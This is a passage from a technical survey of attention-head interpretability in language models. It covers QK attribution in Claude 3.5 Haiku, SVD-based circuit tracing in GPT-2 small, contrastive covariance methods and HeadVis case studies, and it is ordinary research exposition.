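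This doesn't make transcoders redundant. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mix several meanings. Transcoders are also much better at detecting rare, specific things. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects a given two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to that phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

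Whether neurons or transcoders are more faithful depends on the measure. With a small trained correction, the 50 or so most active neurons per layer preserved the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour. The best transcoders still had a higher replacement score than neurons when the number of active units was the same.

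Shabalin and Piotrowski also took a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which they take as a sign that the connections across layers don't match the model's own computation. This is weak evidence for the objection of Lange and colleagues, because a feature that several layers compute together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

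## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, whether they are built from transcoders or neurons. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues proposed a way to explain these patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their method, QK attribution, splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. They tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, including on several prompts where the earlier graphs had left out the decisive step.

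### Splitting a score into pairs

An SAE trained on the residual stream describes the vector at position $i$ as a sum of active features, a constant $b$ and an error $\varepsilon_i$ that the SAE failed to reproduce. Putting this description into the formula for the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big(\sum_q f_q(x_i)\,d_q + b + \varepsilon_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK}\,\Big(\sum_k f_k(x_j)\,d_k + b + \varepsilon_j\Big).$$

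Multiplying out the brackets gives nine kinds of terms, because features, constant and error on the query side each meet features, constant and error on the key side. The terms add up exactly to the score. The most informative ones pair two features:

$$\frac{f_q(x_i)\; f_k(x_j)\;\, d_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

The factor $d_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_k$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The two activations determine how much the pair matters on a particular prompt. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest ones.

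One of their prompts is a version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt with an aunt called Mary Sue. It ends at the second "Aunt Mary", and Haiku continues with "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to show the kind of result they found when a head attends from the second "Mary" to "Sue".

| Feature at the second "Mary" | Paired with "token after Mary" at "Sue" | Paired with "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
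|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The score is the total, 5.0, and nearly all of it comes from two of the four pairs. The other two, the cross terms, are close to zero, so the head makes two separate comparisons. If it compared the positions along a single direction, each entry would be a query strength times a key strength, and the product of the cross terms would equal the product of the other two entries, 5.8. It doesn't, so the table has a rank of at least 2. The first comparison matches a feature X with prev(X), as Olah's note proposed for induction heads. The second is looser and would also raise the score of a different aunt's name.

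Kamath and colleagues also saw the constant on the query side interact with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Haiku has many heads, and most have little effect on any given answer. To find the ones worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the attribution graph. They call this contribution the head loading.

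Head loadings are hard to calculate for a graph built from transcoders or cross-layer transcoders, because an edge can span many layers. At each layer in between, information can pass through any one of the heads or skip attention. A model like GPT-2 small, with 12 heads per layer, therefore has 13 options per layer, which gives 371,293 routes across five layers and about 138 billion across ten.

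Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. A route from one layer to the next passes through at most one head. Each edge then has three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP layer and one straight along the residual stream. The attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\;\alpha^{h}_{ts},$$

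where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $\alpha^{h}_{ts}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the target's position to the source's. Each term of the sum is one head's loading. A head with a large loading both attends to the source and has an OV circuit that turns the source feature into the target feature.

The drawback is that the MLP part of an edge is no longer linear. A transcoder replaces the MLP layer, but SAEs on the residual stream leave it in place between sets of features. The researchers estimate the MLP's effect from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in the source would change the target on this prompt. This estimate may not hold for a larger change or a different prompt, and it may be hard to interpret.

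They also tried two alternatives, SAEs on the output of each attention layer and multi-token transcoders, which are sparse replacements for attention layers. With both, errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Why Haiku attends to "Sally"

The earlier graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which ends at the second "Aunt", showed that Haiku copied "Sally" from the first sentence but not why it attended there. Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the edges from the first "Sally" to the features that promote "Sally" as the next word. Two properties of the first "Sally" raised these heads' scores: it is a name, and more specifically the name of an aunt or uncle.

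The "Sally" position must then have received information about the word before it. Most edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and the same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. These heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because a "first name" feature at "Sally" matches a "title preceding a name" feature at "Aunt". The title feature is also active on words such as "Mr."

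This is the two-step mechanism of an induction head, but the first step looks different from the one in small models. A previous-token head is usually described as attending one position back, whatever the tokens are. Here the attribution explains the attention by the kinds of words involved. But Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, so they can't tell how much the head also depends on "Aunt" being next to "Sally".

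To test the explanation, they took heads with high loadings between the two tokens and varied the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They changed the input to these heads' QK circuits but not their OV circuits, so any effect had to start with a change in attention. When they suppressed the features, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

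Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to produce this effect. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head may start attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which supports this. The explanation of each head can therefore be right while the graph still omits heads that would take over if the first ones failed. The experiment also tests only the match on aunts and uncles, not the more general preference for names.

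### How Haiku checks the colour of a banana

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected Haiku to first work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The answer traces back to a "plausible properties of things" feature in the "yellow" graph and to a "discordant statements" feature in the "red" graph. Both get strong input from banana features and general noun features on the word "banana". These inputs differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains why one leads to "plausible" and the other to "discordant", so graphs without head loadings would leave the difference unexplained.

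The two prompts differ in which heads carry the edges. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carry the edge in the "yellow" prompt, and discordance heads carry it in the "red" prompt. Both sets attend from the colour to "banana". Pairing yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and pairing red with banana does the reverse. The concordance heads' OV circuits turn features of the banana into "plausible properties", and the discordance heads' OV circuits turn them into "discordant statements". The QK circuits therefore compare the colour with the banana, and an analysis that freezes attention patterns leaves this step out.

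The researchers kept the "yellow" prompt but strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of both sets of heads. The concordance heads' attention to "banana" fell, the discordance heads' attention to it rose, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one concordance or discordance head could also change the answer.

Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this may be because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and every check has to pass, while one sign of a mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without doing the multiplication.

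The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 becomes a 6. At "23", features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 pair with the feature for the second number. When the second number is 5, this pairing raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and the effects reverse when it is 6. Again, there was no clear sign that Haiku calculates the sum first. For "36+59=", where Haiku has to produce the answer, the earlier graph showed features for the sum's last digit and approximate size.

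Part of the evidence for the two kinds of heads doesn't depend on the SAEs. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues still call their conclusion preliminary. They don't know which other properties these heads can check, or exactly what the OV circuits use as input. The part of the residual stream that the SAEs failed to reproduce could also contain an explicit calculation of the right answer.

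### Opposites and multiple choice

Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". In the earlier graph, features for "small" led to features for "large" with no explanation of the reversal. A limited set of heads carried the edges between these features. "Opposite" features in the heads' queries and "adjective" features in their keys contributed to their attention. Suppressing the "opposite" features made Haiku offer synonyms of "small" instead, such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

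On the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, a few heads attend to option B because of "correct answer" features there. The constant on the query side makes these heads inclined to attend to correct answers in any context, and cues that the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer strengthen the tendency. The researchers could change Haiku's choice by weakening these features on option B and adding them to option A or C. How Haiku recognizes 1945 as correct is less clear. The graph points to features for the year and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens. (Kamath and colleagues name heads by what they do on one prompt and generally expect them to do other things on other text.)

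### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a position's score, but the attention that position gets also depends on the scores of all the other positions. If "Sue" has the invented score of 5 and the only other position has a score of 3, the softmax gives "Sue" $e^5/(e^5+e^3)$, or 88% of the attention. If the other position has a score of 6 instead, "Sue" gets 27%, even though its table of feature pairs is the same.

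A term can also rank near the top of a list sorted by size and have no effect on attention. This happens when a query feature pairs with the constant on the key side. In a standard attention layer, that pair adds the same amount to every position's score, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, so they have the information about rival positions. But they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter and have to look for them by hand.

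Pairs of features also don't fully account for position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens, which the residual stream need not contain. For example, if a text mentions Mr. Jones before Aunt Sally, "Sally" should attend to "Aunt" and not to "Mr.", but a match between a "first name" feature and a "title" feature fits both titles.

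### Rules for when a feature is active

The case studies on Haiku each explain one prompt. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to describe attention in GPT-2 small with rules that apply to any text. They trained an SAE on the output of each head and used existing SAEs for the features a head reads. For each output feature, they looked for key features that activate it through the OV circuit and for query features that attend to those keys. Each pair of a query feature and a key feature gives a skip-gram rule. For example, one output feature is active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier.

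For each output feature, they kept 100 key features and the best 100 query features for each of those, then ranked the resulting 10,000 candidate pairs by importance. They tested whether the rules could separate the texts that activate a feature most strongly from random texts that don't activate it. About 100 rules per feature worked fairly well for most features, but the fit was worse in later layers. The test is also fairly easy because it leaves out texts that activate a feature only weakly.

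Skip-gram rules leave out the competition between words for attention. One feature seemed to detect the ends of web addresses, with a rule that joins "://" to "com". But if "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature's activation depends partly on something being missing. Such rules are hard to discover by reading the texts that activate a feature, since those texts tend not to contain the suppressing word.

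To test this effect directly, the researchers added distracting words to the start of texts that activate first-layer features. The more copies they added, the less active the features became. Distractors appear to be common, although the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority. Among texts that fit a skip-gram rule, 5% to 25% also contained a distractor.

The researchers also found a few counting rules, such as a feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A single pair of tokens can't describe these rules, because the head spreads its attention over many positions.

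The method assumes that one feature on each side is enough to determine attention, and that the head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. The second assumption fails for a head that attends to a token because it is the previous one, but copies whether that token is an adjective.

### Signals between heads, without an SAE

All these explanations depend on SAEs, which have errors and may divide the residual stream in ways the head does not. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) took the units of explanation from the head's own weights. They applied singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

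$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

The directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the directions $v_k$. Each piece compares one direction on the query side with one on the key side. A GPT-2 small head has 64 pieces, but a few usually account for most of a high score. Franco and Crovella treat the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise. This usually leaves 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three. They found the same on ordinary text.

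The number of pieces each head uses fits what is known about the heads in the IOI circuit. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly uses one piece, and S-inhibition head 8.6 regularly uses about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense because it has to check whether two tokens are identical in every respect.

Franco and Crovella trace a circuit by starting from a name mover and measuring how much each earlier head writes along the directions that matter for the name mover's attention. They keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for 70% of the total, then repeat the process from those heads. This takes one run of the model per prompt and no patching. Only 16 of the 26 heads in the 2022 circuit could appear in such a trace. A version limited to the most frequent connections contained 11 of those 16 (a recall of 0.69) and ten other heads (a precision of 0.52). Some of the extra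 heads may be missing from the 2022 account. For instance, the fuller trace included head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds into both 4.11 and 8.6.

Removing the signal behind a single connection hardly changed the residual stream (the cosine similarity before and after was usually above 0.999), but it made the model worse at the task in almost every case. Doubling the signal made the model better. For some connections into name mover head 9.6, however, removing the signal lowered the head's attention score but improved the model's answers, so a correct explanation of attention doesn't guarantee a correct prediction about behaviour.

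The method considers only heads that put more than half their attention on one token, and it doesn't trace signals from MLP layers. It also keeps only positive terms, although Franco and Crovella saw that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend.

ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, builds on this work and takes the softmax into account. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. If a candidate adds $c_k$ to the score of each position $k$, its credit for the attention from $i$ to $j$ is

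$$\int_0^1 a_{ij}(t)\,\Big(c_j - \sum_{k\le i} a_{ik}(t)\,c_k\Big)\,dt ,$$

where $a_{ik}(t)$ is the attention weight when all the scores are multiplied by $t$. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at position $j$ with what it adds on average across all positions. A candidate that raises every score equally gets no credit, and one that lowers a rival's score can get some.

ACC++ then removes the candidates with the most credit, one after another, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For IOI, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly, or about 17% with 15 positions. The removed candidates are the explanation, though they may not be the smallest set whose removal would bring the weight below the threshold. For models with rotary position embeddings, ACC++ applies the rotation to the residual stream vectors before comparing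 them.

The table compares ACC++ and ACC on the IOI task. ACC is an earlier method that used a linear function in place of the softmax. The last column gives the share of signals for which a language model could write a description that fits the signal's strongest examples better than it fits random text.

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
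| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The graphs are much smaller, but the share of interpretable signals is lowest in the largest model. The standard for interpretability is also modest, because it only separates signals from noise and doesn't measure how good the descriptions are, and another language model acts as the judge. Singular directions may also not match single features. Franco and Crovella had suggested that heads combine several directions so they can recognize more things than they have dimensions, which would make some directions hard to describe on their own.

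In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 takes part whether the correct name comes first or second, but it receives quite different signals in the two cases, which a list of heads would not show. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the correct name comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to". When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. This is consistent with Kissane and colleagues' finding that the circuit tracks which side of "and" the repeated name is on.

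The multilingual model mGPT uses many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals are specific to one language. Closely related languages share more signals, but this evidence is only suggestive because it comes from six pairs of languages.

When an MLP layer writes a signal, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the layer to write it. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace queries, keys and values back through both attention and MLP layers to the input tokens. On GPT-2 small, their method recovers the three connections between classes of heads that Wang and colleagues described, but they evaluated it only on IOI.

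### Testing for a feature chosen in advance

Researchers who already suspect that a head responds to some property can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect query vectors $q$ together with keys $k^{+}$ that match them on the property and keys $k^{-}$ that don't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then calculate

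$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{+})^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^{-})^{\top}\big].$$

Whatever the two kinds of keys have in common cancels out in $\Delta C$. Its rank is the number of dimensions the head uses for the property, and its singular vectors give the directions on the query and key sides. The method requires no training.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each, and swapping both properties between two keys moved all the attention from one key to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, it stored the properties in superposition and the method could not separate them.

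They then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to list items in a requested category, such as fruit. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping the category components of two keys moved some of the attention to the wrong item, far more than changing five random dimensions did. But not all of the attention moved, so these heads must also use other information.

A second experiment used prompts that assign nine objects to boxes and ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A model can find the box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. In the heads that Lee and colleagues examined, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either component moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

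The scores can then be divided into an order component, an identity component and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order component wrongly favoured one box and the identity component wrongly favoured another. These errors would be hard to see in the attention pattern alone. The division depends somewhat on which component is removed first, because any overlap counts towards that component.

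The main limitation is that researchers have to choose the property beforehand, so the remainder shows that something is missing but not what. The chosen property may also differ from the units the model uses. For example, the researchers defined two multidimensional properties, but the small heads split them into independent one-dimensional parts.

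## Four attention heads studied over all kinds of text

Researchers often name an attention head after the one task they studied it on, and the name can mislead. Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 of GPT-2 small a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of the correct name on IOI prompts. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found that overall it improves the model's predictions. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On IOI prompts the correct answer is a name from earlier in the text, so the same behaviour lowers the correct answer's logit.

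In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku using a tool of the same name, which they built at Anthropic to show what a head does across a large, general collection of text. A researcher picks a head that stands out on some metric, browses texts in which it attends strongly, and forms a guess about what it does. The researcher can then run QK attribution on any pair of tokens. A similar calculation for the OV circuit shows which features at the attended token lead to which features in the head's output. The features come from a sparse dictionary with 10 million entries.

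### A head that matches rhymes

One metric, the induction score, measures how closely a head's attention follows the literal induction pattern on ordinary text. Haiku has induction heads throughout its layers. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation or its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

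One of these looser heads matches sounds in verse. In one text, a line ends with "dream" and a later line with "gleam". From the second token of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. QK attribution pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In the terms of Olah's note, the query holds a feature X and the key holds prev(X), but X is a sound instead of a particular token. The OV circuit still copies literally, as in any induction head, turning "the current token is a line break" into a push towards another line break.

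This explains both why the head attends to the line break and what it copies from there. But Luger and colleagues don't report how many of the head's texts fit the explanation. The induction score can't be used to measure this, because it covers only repeated tokens.

### A head with three unrelated behaviours

Researchers had already studied one of Haiku's early-layer heads because it helps the model keep track of the width of the current line. On general text, the same head attends

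- from a line break to the previous line break, which is the behaviour already known;
- from the second part of a split word to the first, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability";
- from the last three digits of a year to the first digit, because Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776".

These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples Luger and colleagues examined. To see whether the behaviours also differ inside the head, the researchers collected its query, key and output vectors for the token pairs on which it had the largest effect, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The researchers use such plots to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. High-variance directions may have little influence on attention,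 and behaviours that overlap in a plot may be separate in dimensions it doesn't show.

When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit. The attributions paired a feature for "1" at the key with a feature for the particular three digits at the query, which fits a simple rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. An attribution accounts for one score on one text, so the attribution for 1776 would look the same whether the behaviour ended at 1986 or at 1999.

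### A head that selects answers

Kamath and colleagues had found heads that attend to the correct option in the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on general text, and none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. The plots that had separated the line-width head's behaviours could not separate this head's, because its vectors form one continuous cloud.

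Attributions showed more of a pattern. In every example, the OV circuit copies the content of the attended token, and the QK circuit pairs a key feature that means roughly "this is the relevant content" with a query feature that means "about to produce that content". The examples included a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, and the individual features were entirely different in each. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore do one general thing or many specific things that share a template.

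The head's weights give some evidence that it does one thing. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. The features they found represent other kinds of relevant content, although they are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. This is possible because the key matrix maps vectors to ones with far fewer coordinates. For example, a matrix that adds two coordinates together sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same number. The query side gave a similar result. The same analysis of a year feature in the line-width head found only other features about years.

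Their best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, meaning it has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they can't yet state the function precisely enough to test it, because almost any token a head attends to could pass for "relevant content". With a more precise description, a person or another model could check thousands of examples and mark the exceptions.

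### A head that suppresses members of the same set

The fourth head is in the middle layers and attends mostly between the names of places, people and teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. This suggested that the head attends to things that don't belong together, so Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test this. In a list of countries, the head attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country outside Europe.

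They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in a certain country, although one is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. By chance, this would happen in 20% of them.

The QK circuit explains this. The researchers computed the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, then subtracted the averages so that only the differences between countries and between cities remained. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and close to zero (+0.01) for a country and cities elsewhere.

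So the head can attend to the foreign city without detecting that it is foreign. It gives the country's own cities low scores and the foreign city an ordinary one, and the softmax then gives the foreign city more attention. For example, if each of the four local cities scored 2 below the foreign city, the foreign city would get 65% of the attention on the five cities.

The pattern is much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others connect places that are all in the same region. The 98% figure applies to sentences written to fit the rule, so it doesn't measure how much of the head's activity the rule explains. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does, even with places.

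One example that looked like an exception turned out to fit the rule. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed that an Ivory Coast feature at the query was paired with a Zambian feature at "a". The researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names to test whether the difference between the countries mattered.

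| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

Zambia and its capital got the low attention that the rule predicts. But the other 51 countries are as foreign to Zambia as Ivory Coast is, and half of them got less than a third of the attention that Ivory Coast got. The mismatch therefore explains only some of the original 0.87.

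The researchers still had to explain why a word like "a" carried a Zambian feature. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They searched for heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the Zambian features that the later head reads. This is K-composition, and someone who looked only at which tokens the later head attends to would miss it. This may be one reason attention patterns are harder to interpret in the middle layers than in the early ones.

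### Polysemantic heads and high-rank heads

The line-width head is polysemantic, but polysemanticity means something different for a head than for a neuron. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly it fires. If it fires equally strongly for French text and for closing brackets, later layers receive the same input from it in both cases. They can distinguish the two only by using the outputs of other neurons as well, which is superposition. A polysemantic neuron that the model can use therefore implies superposition.

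A head can write many different vectors. It could add one direction to the residual stream when handling years and a perpendicular one when handling split words, and a later component could read either without using any other head's output. So a head can be polysemantic without superposition, though it can also take part in attention superposition. Luger and colleagues haven't determined which applies to the line-width head.

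The answer-selection head raises a different problem, because a head can make dozens of separate comparisons and write to dozens of dimensions. A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so labeling both explains much of what it does. Even if all of a head's comparisons and outputs serve one purpose, researchers have to find a description that covers them all.

This is hard when no familiar rule covers all the comparisons, not just because the rank is high. Copying a token also takes many dimensions, because there are so many tokens, but the rule "copy whatever is there" covers every case. Luger and colleagues doubt that a sum of rank-1 heads could approximate every real head well. They think that most of the true units of attention may have a rank between 2 and 6, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features, but that some may need nearly the full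 dimension of a head.

### Testing a complete description

A complete description of a head would let someone predict where it attends, strongly or weakly, what it writes, and when it does nothing, on text chosen at random. None of the four descriptions of Haiku's heads has passed such a test. For the line-width head, Luger and colleagues suggest building three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether together they reproduce the original's output. For a head with one function, they would want a written description that is accurate across the whole range of text.

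Such a description would also have to cover competition between tokens. A head can implement a rule like "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed such a rule.

The work on head 10.7 comes closest to a full test. McDougall and colleagues first checked the head's OV and QK circuits across the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that the OV circuit lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, the QK circuit gives the token the highest score when the query is a prediction of that same token.

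They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept the head's output from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to predict there, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They scored the description by

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{described}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} .$$

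Here $D_{\text{described}}$ is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions when the head keeps only its described behaviour, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the divergence when the head's whole direct effect on the output is replaced with its average. If $D_{\text{removed}}$ were 0.100 and $D_{\text{described}}$ were 0.023, the description would explain 77% of the effect.

The description explained 76.9% of the head's effect on OpenWebText. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it could write (the OV side) preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss came from the OV side. On the 1% of tokens where the head mattered most, the description explained 88.1%.

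This test is demanding because it covers the head's effect on general text, including cases nobody selected. It is more lenient about attention because the stripped-down head still uses the real head's attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so the test doesn't check whether the description can predict those weights. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a copy.

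### How many heads researchers have described

It would take enormous effort to study thousands of heads as closely as head 10.7. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automated part of the job. They gave a language model samples of a head's attention patterns and had it write a short Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. If $A$ is the real pattern and $\hat A$ the predicted one, they scored the program by the overlap

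$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})} .$$

For each head, they then chose the best program from the whole collection. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama-1.1B.

A crude program can score quite well on this measure. Suppose a head always puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on the previous one. A program that predicts 100% on the first token gets an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 67%, even though it misses the attention to the previous token, which is the only part of the pattern that moves with the text. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues note that many of their high-scoring programs are not very complex. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head.

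They also replaced the real attention patterns in the models with the programs, starting with the best fits. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads didn't significantly lower accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks, and they conclude that programs can almost completely capture the role of that many heads. This conclusion is too strong, because deleting the same heads did about as little harm on those benchmarks until roughly half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. For most of these heads, the benchmarks therefore can't distinguish a good explanation from none. GPT-2 and Llama-3B did predict text better with the programs than with the heads deleted, at every level tested, so the programs capture some of what the heads do. But a substantial share of heads had an overlap below 60%. The programs also came from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which a head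 that selects answers would play little role.

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) described the other half of the head, its output. They multiplied out each head's OV circuit to get a table of how strongly every input token promotes every output token. They then picked the input tokens the head acts on most strongly and had a language model look for a pattern in the tokens these promote. This gave a description for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and for 60% to 96% of those in the middle and upper layers.

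Further tests suggest that such tables reflect what heads do. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads that the tables linked to country capitals, a model's accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. But a description of a head's most prominent outputs may omit others, and context can change what a head does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tables' scores for turning a word into its last letter correlated at 0.67 with the heads' outputs when each head could attend only to the word itself, and at 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

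These shares can't be added together, because Hayes and colleagues predict where heads attend, while Elhelo and Geva describe what heads write. Neither study shows how many heads have a good account of both. Friedman and colleagues connected the two in their rules for GPT-2 small, but they scored the rules on a sample of 100 features per head and didn't measure how much of each head's effect the rules explain. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia. The pages show metrics and example texts, but someone still has to work out what each head does.

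Counting explained heads also assumes that the head is a sensible unit. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the weights of heads and MLP layers into singular directions and trained a mask to keep only the directions needed for a task. They found that on IOI, a small subset of directions within the name movers accounted for most of those heads' contribution, and they argue that a single name mover contains several overlapping functions. That evidence comes from narrow tasks, and splitting weights into singular directions may divide one function into several pieces.

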